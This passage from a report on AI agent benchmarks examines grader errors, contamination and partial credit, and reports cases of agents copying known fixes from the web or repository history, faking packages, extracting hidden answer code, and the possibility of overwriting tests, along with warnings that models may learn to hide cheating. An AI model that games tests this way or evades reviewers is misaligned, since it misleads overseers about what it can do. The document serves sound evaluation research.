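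Someone who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate, $p = (q-f)/(s-f)$. This is the correction applied earlier to the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. Estimating *s* and *f* requires a sample of hand-graded answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that most evaluations report only the raw share of answers the judge accepted. It recommends correcting this figure and giving a margin of error that reflects the limited size of both the test and the hand-graded sample.

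The correction fails when the judge is poor, because *s* − *f* is then small and dividing by it greatly magnifies any error. With *s* − *f* at 0.8, an error of one point in *q* becomes 1.25 points, and at 0.1 it becomes 10. Fiedler first corrected the biology scores with one set of error rates for both models, and the estimated gap moved even further from the truth, to −33.0 points with Mistral Large. Using separate rates for each model gave an uncertainty range from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful. A third method, PPI++, starts from the hand-graded answers and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. It got the direction of the gap right but made the gap about three times too large. Fiedler advises making weaker claims in such cases.

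### How each type of grader goes wrong

| Grader | Typical false fail | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | A correct solution differs from the reference in a detail the tests check | The solution breaks on inputs that no test covers |
| Check of the final state | The agent reached a valid result that the checker doesn't allow for | The checked items are right, but the agent did damage elsewhere |
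| Text matching | The right answer is worded or formatted differently | The reply contains the right text along with wrong or irrelevant text |
| Judging model | The judge lacks evidence, or misreads an unusual answer | The judge accepts a plausible or even empty reply |
| Expert with a rubric | The rubric leaves out a valid approach | The expert overlooks a fault in a long piece of work |
| Pairwise comparison | The loser may also have done the task | The winner may not have done the task |

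More tests don't help if they all resemble each other. KernelBench, which asks models to write fast programs for graphics chips, runs each program on random inputs and compares the results with a reference program's. The inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs graded correct by 31 percentage points. They also mention relu, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero passes.

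Checks of the final state can go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. This lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 points. State checks can also be too easy to satisfy. CVE-Bench has agents attack websites, and one method is to make the database pause and infer its contents from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, where it could appear without having run. This raised scores by 32.5 points.

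*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), the successor to OSWorld, gives two more examples. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the stops along the way, a driving route would pass. In another task, an agent can upload a code repository as instructed and unknowingly publish a secret key with it. A grader that checks only for the repository would miss this, which is why Zhu and colleagues recommend also checking things the agent had no reason to touch.

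In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, some graders check only whether the right text appears somewhere in the agent's reply. For tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", a judging model accepted empty replies. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these errors inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

Some work, such as an edited photo or a polite email, has no single correct form, so a model or a person has to judge it. In OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab breaks these judgments into yes-or-no questions and tests each judge on results already known to be right or almost right. Judging models decide 11.5% of the benchmark's total score and no more than half of the score for any task.

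Pairwise comparison needs no standard of success, since the grader only picks the better of two results. But a win rate of 70% doesn't show whether either agent's work is usable. If a model makes the comparisons instead of people, Fiedler notes that the error formula still applies, with *p* now the share of comparisons in which people would prefer the first agent.

### Measuring false passes

To find false passes, researchers have to re-examine work that the grader accepted. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, another selection, with 300 tasks. They had GPT-4o read each issue, find where new tests belonged in the project, and write them. They then ran the new tests on the reference solution and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When a patch behaved differently from the reference solution, two of the researchers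 read the code and decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

One of these tasks comes from seaborn, a charting library, where a curve-fitting function crashed when some of the data was missing. The original test has missing values in both the *x* and *y* columns. One agent's patch removes missing values from each column separately and raises an error if their lengths then differ. The patch passed the test, but it fails when only *x* has a missing value.

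Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 26 of them in Verified. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. They also found a fault in the software that reads the test results. SWE-bench finds each test's name and outcome by searching a log for text patterns, and it misread entries that ran over two lines. In a Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Fixing the software changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks and exposed more false passes. Repairing both the tests and the software exposed a total of 345 false passes in the two benchmarks.

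The effect on scores was small. On the Verified leaderboard of December 2024, the top two agents dropped from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%, and 11 of the 45 entries changed rank.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers found many more false passes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model write subtly wrong versions of each reference solution, then write tests to catch the ones that passed the existing tests. Of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025, the UTBoost tests rejected 105 and the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. The runner-up lost only 12 points and took the lead, so the original tests had favored some agents more than others.

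The 19.8% figure is probably somewhat too high. Yao and colleagues overturned only 7.6% of passes on the same benchmark, though they used a different sample of attempts. Part of the difference may be that the higher figure reflects a stricter view of what counts as correct. In one Django task, the agent has to change how a database password is passed to another program, and 25 patches failed the new tests because they don't convert numeric passwords to text. It is debatable whether a fix for that issue has to do so.

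Adding tests can also create false fails. Yu, Cao and colleagues reviewed their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the reference solution, so they corrected these tests by hand. A stricter grader usually lowers *f*, but without such a review it may also lower *s*.

### Measuring false fails

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for the opposite error. They took 150 published attempts by agents that operate websites or desktop software, drawn from five benchmarks that had scored them as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed every attempt, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' answers: the 74 on which the models had disagreed in some way and 30 on which they had agreed.

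| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

In total, 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). WebArena wrongly failed some runs because it graded them by matching text. OSWorld's checkers rejected valid solutions that their authors hadn't thought of, and one of its tasks asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where they ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked.

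The samples for each benchmark are small. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts in 24 WorkArena failures, but the true rate among failures could still be as high as about 14%. WorkArena's graders may also be too lenient, as Xiao and Cai found with a scheduling task in its successor, WorkArena++. Dong and colleagues couldn't have found false passes because they sampled only runs graded as failures.

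For the same reason, the audit doesn't give the value of *s*. It measures how much of the rejected work was correct, while *s* depends on how much of the correct work was rejected. Converting one to the other requires knowing how many of the passes were genuine. Suppose a benchmark reports a pass rate of 40%, and an audit finds that 10% of the failures were correct work. Correcting for those failures adds 6 points and raises the rate to 46%. But if 15% of the passes were also false, correcting for them subtracts 6 points, and the original 40% was right. Correcting only one kind of error can therefore make a score less accurate. UTBoost has the reverse limitation, since it re-examines only passes.

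The 15.3% also depends on which agents made the attempts. If the agents were stronger and the graders stayed the same, a larger share of the recorded failures would be false, as in the table for the hypothetical grader above.

### How well do judges agree?

The two models in this audit gave the same verdict on 92.7% of the attempts. That sounds better than it is, because most of the attempts were real failures. Two reviewers who each picked 85% of the attempts at random and called them real failures would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

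$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

The agreement statistic is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two models reached 0.71 across all 150 attempts. On the 104 attempts that people also reviewed, the two human groups reached 0.59, while comparisons between a human group and a model gave only 0.19 to 0.32. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.71, because the 104 attempts include every one on which the models disagreed and so are harder than average. Still, close agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right, since they may make the same mistakes.

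These disagreements affect the estimate of how often the benchmarks' graders were wrong. On the same 104 attempts, Claude judged 7.7% of the graders' verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other human group judged 20.2% wrong. Dong and colleagues settled disputed cases by majority vote, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee the right answer.

A judge's verdicts also depend on the evidence it sees. Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and found 8 false fails instead of 14, while Claude changed 13 and found 6 instead of 10.

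### Full completion or partial credit

Everything so far has treated an attempt as either a pass or a failure. For long tasks this throws away a lot of information, because an agent that misses one step at the end gets the same zero as an agent that did nothing. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and its graders check an average of 27 points in each. It reports both the share of tasks completed in full and an average score with partial credit. These are the results at launch for the three models that could take several actions per step:

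| Model | Fully completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Both columns describe the same attempts. GPT-5.5 is 5 points behind Claude Opus 4.7 on completed tasks but slightly ahead on partial credit. If completed tasks earn full credit, Claude Opus 4.8 must have averaged 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete.

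Scores with partial credit can't be compared with scores without it. Suppose a newer model gets 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit. That is a gain of about 18 points over the launch score of 54.8%, which also includes partial credit. Comparing it with the launch score without partial credit, 20.6%, would make the gain look like 52 points.

Grading errors also affect full-completion and partial-credit scores differently. Suppose a task has 27 checks, each of which wrongly rejects correct work 1% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect solution passes all of them with probability $0.99^{27}$, or about 76%. If the task requires full completion, *s* is therefore 0.76, and no agent's expected score can be higher. With partial credit and equal weights, a perfect solution loses only one percentage point on average. However, requiring full completion limits the effect of false passes,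 because an attempt with several faults counts as complete only if the grader misses all of them.

Partial credit has a different weakness. It rewards work nobody can use. One OSWorld 2.0 task is to file an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails, and a new email may arrive midway that changes what the claim should include. An agent that misses the email might still pass most of the checks, but an accounts department would presumably send the claim back. None of the models XLANG Lab plotted completed any of the longest tasks, those expected to take a person more than 163 minutes, though partial scores remained high. Full completion is the more useful measure for someone who wants to hand over a whole job. Partial credit is more useful to a developer comparing agents that rarely finish, as long as the checks measure real progress and have sensible weights.

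## Can an agent pass without the capability?

A pass can be misleading even when the grader makes no mistake. If an agent finds the original programmer's fix online and copies it, the fix rightly passes the tests, but this doesn't show that the agent could have fixed the bug itself. An agent can also pass by following a trivial strategy that the scoring happens to reward, by remembering the solution from training, or by exploiting the grader. These routes need different remedies, since blocking web access, for example, doesn't stop an agent from using a solution it remembers.

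### Trivial strategies

An agent that does nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, beating a GPT-4o agent. All of its passes came from impossible requests, where the correct result is to leave the bookings unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks but only 6% of the retail tasks, so doing nothing scores much lower on retail.

These free passes make the GPT-4o agent's 35% hard to interpret. It could have completed anywhere from 0% to 56% of the requests that the rules allow, which make up 62% of the tasks, depending on how many of its passes were on impossible requests. Refusing an impossible request is a useful skill, so these tasks are worth keeping, but reporting the two groups separately would reveal an agent that never acts.

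An agent that dumps the whole database into its reply can pass some tasks, as can an agent that says nothing. The dump works in 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, where the grader searches the reply for text copied from the database.

Such faults are quick to find, because a do-nothing agent takes minutes to write and should score close to zero. For a programming benchmark, the equivalent is an empty patch. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that an empty patch fails all 642 tasks in their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. This check can miss tasks that a nearly empty solution would pass. One task they discarded asks for a cache, which stores data for reuse. Its tests covered only the cases where something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

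Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for odd patterns in trial runs, such as an agent that succeeds only on the difficult tasks. In CVE-Bench, the benchmark of attacks on websites, they noticed that agents passed one type of attack every time. The agents could directly access the server that the website was supposed to contact, and removing that access lowered success rates by 10%.

### Remembering the solution

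OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, including the Django task with the unstated `edit_only` parameter. OpenAI then tested its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorization of the benchmark.

For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out what the other model knew. It had the task's ID, description, reference solution and tests. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's answer, and adapt to earlier replies. After each turn, a judging model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff read the examples they published.

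All three models reproduced parts of the benchmark:

- GPT-5.2 got a hint from the issue about Django's login code and wrote out the two-line fix. It included the check for a missing password, which the hint doesn't mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed by a fix in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash got only a task ID. It reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including the line numbers, for a Django bug that let usernames end in a line break.

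Nobody can work out a comment's exact wording or a line number from general programming skill, so this is strong evidence that all three developers had trained their models on at least some of the material. It doesn't show how much that training raised the models' scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong recall, and a model that can recite a two-line fix might have been able to write it without having seen it. A model may also have learned something useful from a fix it can't recite, such as the name of a new parameter.

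The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 passed all of them from memory, they added 6.2 percentage points to its score. The true effect could be smaller, because some of those passes may have been good guesses, or larger, because memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks. OpenAI says it found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but it does not say how much better.

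Measuring the inflation would require equally difficult tasks that the model can't have seen. Comparing its scores on tasks it remembers with its scores on tasks it doesn't could mislead, because well-known bugs with short fixes are probably easier both to remember and to solve.

OpenAI ran the same test on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases of contamination. No model produced a complete reference solution word for word, but a model that hasn't memorized the fix can still search for it.

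### Finding the solution during the test

The original fixes for SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro tasks are usually on GitHub. In some versions of the benchmarks, the agent's copy of the repository also contained the fixes, because its history included later changes.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published by the software company Cursor in June 2026, Jain had a model review 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The reviewing model was given the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix. Most often, the agent had found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost word for word.

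Jain then removed the repository history and blocked web access except to approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Retrieved fixes account for 63% of the original score, or about 55 of its 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14 points when web access was blocked. If the model still solved everything it had previously solved without copying, it also solved about three-quarters of the tasks for which it had copied the answer, so it could have written most of those fixes itself. The 14-point fall is therefore a better estimate of the inflation than the 63%. It isn't exact, because blocking the web also removes documentation that an agent might use legitimately, and some of the lost passes were probably on broken tasks, where the published fix reveals requirements that the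 instruction leaves out.

Cursor sells a model that competes with Claude and promotes its own private benchmark, so it stands to gain from this result. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost more points than any other model it tested, and other evidence supports the result. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work for Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, report that a frontier model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 make up 15.6% of the benchmark, close to Jain's 14 points.

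Retrieval also exaggerates progress. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses projects in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points when both ran at their highest effort setting with the usual access to history and the web. Without that access, the lead shrank to 6.0 points, because Opus 4.8's score fell while Opus 4.6's barely changed. More than half the apparent improvement therefore came from retrieving more answers. GPT models generally lost fewer points than Opus models in Jain's runs when access was closed, so retrieval can also distort comparisons between companies.

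In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) found that more capable models cheated more on SWE-Bench Pro, but only up to a point. They looked for passes in which the agent had knowingly exploited the test, usually by reading the fix in the repository history. The share of passed tasks with such a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for the newer Fable 5.1 and 0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues caution that the models did not all have the same access to the web and the history. They also checked whether Fable 5.1's share fell only because it had failed the tasks it no longer cheated on, and found that this explained just 7 points of the drop.

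Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, argues that looking for the answer is a habit models learn from training environments that leak solutions, rather than a sign of intelligence. The newest models do it less, which fits this explanation better than the idea that retrieval grows with ability. But when Gui gave models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, nearly every model still looked for it, mostly on the hardest problems.

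### When is looking things up fair?

Programmers look things up all the time, and employers expect them to read documentation. If another project has already published a fix for the same bug, adapting it may be the best solution. Jain accepts that some benchmarks should allow broad access because they test how well an agent uses its surroundings.

One reasonable test is whether the information an agent uses would have been available to the person who originally did the work. The programmer who first fixed a SWE-bench bug could read the manual and old discussions, but not the pull request containing the fix, because it didn't exist yet. An agent that copies this pull request shows that it can find published fixes, which is useful for updating old software but is little evidence that it can fix new bugs.

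However, it is hard to make everything in a task's environment match an earlier date. In one task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for handling data, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on its machine. That copy already included the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went to look for the fix.

Jain also saw more attempts to find the answer when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. A benchmark should therefore state which sources an agent may use, and anyone reporting a score should describe the access the agent actually had.

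### Gaming the grader

Some agents pass by exploiting the grader, without producing a working solution. Luo and colleagues report that a Berkeley team obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks. This shows that those graders can be exploited, but measuring how often models do so requires records of real runs.

Dan and colleagues found a few such runs on their version of SWE-Bench Pro. Some agents needed a software package they couldn't download, so they made a fake one outside the patch they were supposed to submit. Their work passed when the grader ran on the machine they had used, but failed on a clean copy with only the patch applied. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this on three tasks, too few to affect its score much, but a model's score can become almost meaningless if it games the grader more often.

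METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, found cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and published the results in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in working time for a skilled person) at which the model succeeds half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

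The estimate depends mostly on how one counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. One problem is that the test has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's coverage of METR's results, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore either behind Mythos Preview or far ahead of it, depending on the rule. METR believes, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far beyond the best existing models. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly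 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that copied answers are also a problem on SWE-Bench Pro.

If testers choose the rule after seeing the results, they can pick one that produces the ranking they want. So they should fix the rule in advance and publish it, along with the number of attempts it affected. Ideally they would also publish the score under alternative rules, as METR did.

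Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the agent didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves an easier set of tasks, because agents tend to cheat on hard ones. In METR's case, it left no data for several of the informative long tasks. Counting cheating as failure is the best default for someone who wants work done without cheating, but it can underestimate what the model can do. In Jain's data, treating every retrieved fix as a failure would give Opus 4.8 a score of about 32%, but the model solved 73% when it had to work without the answers. Where testers have the resources, closing the loophole and rerunning the tasks is better than any of the three rules.

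### What each defense costs

Keeping both tasks and solutions private protects against agents recalling the solutions or looking them up. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* has 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 commercial ones. The commercial tasks come from 18 private repositories owned by startups, and Scale AI publishes scores on them without releasing the tasks. OpenAI's reviewers could read the public tasks and found that about 30% were broken, but nobody outside Scale AI and its partners can check whether the private tasks are any better.

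Readers also have to trust whoever runs a private benchmark. CursorBench, Cursor's private benchmark, lets agents use their tools as they would in real work because the answers aren't online. That makes it more realistic than a sealed test, but Cursor is grading its own product alongside its rivals'. Private tasks are also expensive to write. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI had experts in each field write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results.

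Using new tasks limits memorization while keeping more of the benchmark public. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench keep collecting new GitHub issues, and a model can't have memorized a fix written after its training ended. But the fix is already public when the issue becomes a task, so an agent with web access can still copy it. Changing the tasks also makes scores harder to compare over time, and people have had less time to find faults in the new ones.

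Restricting what an agent can access stops it from looking up a solution, but not from recalling one it saw in training. Testers can block specific websites or allow only approved ones. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses the first method, hiding the repository history and blocking GitHub's addresses, and warns that its fixes may be incomplete. Dan and colleagues use the second, allowing a connection only to the model. When they left the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted sites that host code, and 25 downloaded the repository the task came from.

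A block can fail even after it has been tested. Luo and colleagues found that one of their repairs stopped the exact method an agent had used but left the same protected information available by another path. They now run new attempts after each repair and review those too. Stricter blocks also make the test less like a programmer's ordinary work, and an agent that is good at finding and using documentation gets no credit for that skill.

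Reviewing the record of each run can catch tricks that nobody thought to block, without changing the agent's working conditions. But it takes a lot of work, and the judgments can be difficult. Luo and colleagues had models review 3,810 passing runs. To call a pass a violation, the models needed evidence showing how the agent had exploited the test, that it had done so knowingly, and that the exploit had affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. When two of the researchers labeled 39 runs themselves, they agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them (87%). Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, so much of that agreement could have come from chance. One of the two researchers was consistently stricter than the other.

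The AI company Poolside found that agents could look up solutions in all four of the agent benchmarks it used for its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). It removed the leaked history, had a model check every run for copying, and then did a manual review. It found no significant cheating. Combining these defenses is good practice, but readers can't check a developer's claims about its own models unless it also releases the runs.

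Review works only if the cheating is visible. METR warns that if future models show much less bad behavior, they may have learned to avoid detection. This could in principle explain some of the drop that Luo and colleagues saw in the newest models. Sealing the environment avoids this problem because it keeps the agent from reaching a fix to copy, whether or not a reviewer notices the attempt.

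## How are bad tasks found and repaired?

### Checks before release

Researchers found most of the faults described so far after the benchmark was in use. A few simple checks would have caught some of them earlier.

The quickest way to find a bad task is to run its reference solution in the finished environment and grade it like an agent's work. If the solution fails, something is wrong with the task. Running it several times also exposes tests whose outcome depends on timing or chance. Running an agent that does nothing checks for the opposite problem, tasks that can be passed without doing any work, which is how such tasks were found in τ-bench.

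Asking people to attempt the task is a better test of the instruction. The task's author knows what the grader checks and can easily overlook a missing detail, but someone who has seen only the instruction will get stuck or guess wrong without it. If several competent people fail for the same reason, the task is probably at fault. The drawback is that some tasks take a person hours.

Experts can review a task faster than they can do it, but they miss many faults. ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, went through several rounds of review by its authors and nine subject experts. Tu, Wang and colleagues still found 12 faults, all of which the benchmark's authors confirmed (*Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, 2026). One instruction is to analyze `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads a different file. Another is to list drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but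 the grader checks for ordinary names such as "Foscarnet".

In both cases, each part of the task looks fine on its own, and the fault appears only when someone compares two parts. Tu and colleagues suggest that after people write a solution, its arbitrary choices seem obvious to them, so they forget to state those choices in the instruction.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues collected checks like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, faults others had reported, and their own experience building benchmarks. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has 43 items in three parts.

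| Part | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome validity | 20 | The grader accepts every valid final state; there is evidence that a judging model agrees with people |
| Task validity | 10 | The agent can't reach the answers; the setup doesn't change over time; an automatic solver can do every task |
| Reporting | 13 | The authors give confidence intervals, results for human experts and for trivial agents, and an estimate of how much known flaws matter |

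The outcome items that apply to a benchmark depend on its type of grader. For example, a benchmark that matches text has to handle words like "not", and one that runs code on random inputs has to vary the inputs' shape as well as their values.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had faults in outcome validity, seven had faults in task validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Eight had weaknesses in their design or implementation that their developers didn't acknowledge.

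Each benchmark received one point for every applicable checklist item it satisfied, and the points were averaged within each part of the checklist. This average is a poor measure of how serious a benchmark's faults are. For example, SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's machine. An agent could list and overwrite the archive's contents without the password, so it could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100%. This flaw violates only one checklist item, but it could make a score worthless.

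The checklist is therefore more useful as a list of things to try than as a rating. Zhu and colleagues used it that way, running an experiment for each problem they found with it. But to satisfy an item such as "each task is verified to be solvable", someone still has to go through hundreds of tasks.

### What turns up after release

Repeated attempts by agents provide much more evidence about a task. Their trajectories, the records of everything an agent did during a run, may show that several agents produced working solutions but failed on the same line of a test. Users also report problems. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, model-assisted checks and attempts to exploit its graders before release, yet within months its public trackers had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks.

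A report shows that someone had trouble with a task, but it may be wrong about the cause. Buchanan and colleagues found that some of the fixes users proposed only removed the symptom, for example by loosening the text pattern that a test looks for. Such a fix can stop the test from rejecting correct solutions but make it accept incorrect ones.

Some tasks are sound at release but break later because something they depend on outside the benchmark changes, such as a software package or a website. This is called drift. The broken Chrome tasks in OSWorld are one example. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, one task needed a YouTube video, and another used a public protein database whose notation for certain parts of a protein had changed.

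Rerunning the reference solution at regular intervals is an easy way to detect drift, because if a solution that used to pass now fails, something must have changed. It won't catch a change that breaks a different approach but not the reference solution. It also catches some drift that hardly affects agents. The reference solution for one Terminal-Bench task, `rstan-to-pystan`, had stopped working, but agents passed the task 58.3% of the time both before and after the repair.

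The usual remedy is to pin the version of each package and copy outside material into the environment, as the maintainers did with the YouTube video. A frozen environment gives repeatable results, but over time it becomes less like the current web or current software.

### Using models as auditors

Reading tasks one at a time is slow for people, so several groups now have language models do it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such audit. Its system, Auto Benchmark Audit, covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, many of which test plain question answering rather than agents.

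One agent downloads a benchmark and records where each task keeps its instruction, reference answer and grader. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reads these files and looks for faults in the instruction, environment or grading. It is told to imagine giving the instruction to five experienced developers and to ask whether most would produce something the tests accept. A fault is minor if a competent person could work around it with some effort, and major if no amount of expertise would help. The audit costs about $0.60 per task.

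The system found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, and minor faults only in another 15.1%.

| Domain | Tasks audited | Major faults | Minor faults only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and text | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
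| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |

Mathematics does best, probably because most of its tasks have a single numerical answer and need no special environment. About two-thirds of the major faults in mathematics tasks are in the instructions. In the safety group, about half of the major faults are in the grading, which often relies on model judges or rubrics.

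The high figure for safety comes partly from three benchmarks, BenchmarkCards, BenchRisk and PrefCleanBench, in which the system flagged 338 of 343 tasks. Without them, the figure would be about 37%. When the system flags nearly every task in a benchmark, the likely cause is one flaw they all share or a rubric that doesn't suit the benchmark.

Some faults are easy to confirm. MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, includes a painting of the Annunciation by Fra Angelico with a question about what kind of place it was made for. The answer key lists a royal palace, but he painted it for a convent in Florence. A model that recognizes the painting would choose "religious institution" and lose the point.

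### How far to trust the 25.7%

Wang and colleagues checked 56 of the major findings by hand, taken from 12 well-known benchmarks. They judged 73% of them correct, or 91% if partly correct findings count.

One set of fixes by Terminal-Bench's maintainers addressed 21 separate faults that could mislead an agent. The system found 14 of them, a recall of 66.7%. Of its 24 findings on the tasks those fixes covered, 14 matched a fix, a precision of 58.3%. Counting partial matches raises recall to 81.0% and precision to 70.8%.

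These figures can be used to correct the headline number. Multiplying the share of flagged tasks by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the faults the system missed:

$$0.257 \times \frac{0.583}{0.667} \approx 0.22.$$

The number of flagged tasks could be close to the number of faulty ones even if four in ten flags are wrong, because the false alarms and missed faults are about equal in number. The list of flagged tasks would be much less reliable than that count.

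This is only an illustration, because the precision and recall come from a different kind of audit. The comparison with the maintainers used Claude Opus 4.6 with access to agents' trajectories, while the 25.7% comes from Opus 4.7 reading only the task files. All 24 findings concern tasks the maintainers had already decided to change, so they don't show how often the system wrongly flags a sound task. Wang and colleagues describe the fixes as independent of their findings, but Buchanan and colleagues had used model auditors to help find those fixes, so some of the agreement may be between one model and another.

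People have also audited some of the same coding benchmarks, which allows another comparison. The audit without trajectories found major faults in 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI's engineers found at least 82 such tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, it found 85 among 731 tasks, compared with 200 and 249 in OpenAI's two reviews. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it found major faults in 5 tasks and minor faults in 19, and the maintainers eventually repaired 28. The 14.1% figure for coding is therefore probably too low. Medicine and safety have no such comparison, and their much higher figures could be too high or too low.

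Reading trajectories, the records of what agents did, helps an auditor find bad tasks. Across eight benchmarks, it raised the share of tasks flagged with a major fault by an average of 8.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues checked 25 major findings of this kind on SWE-bench Verified and found that 92% were correct.

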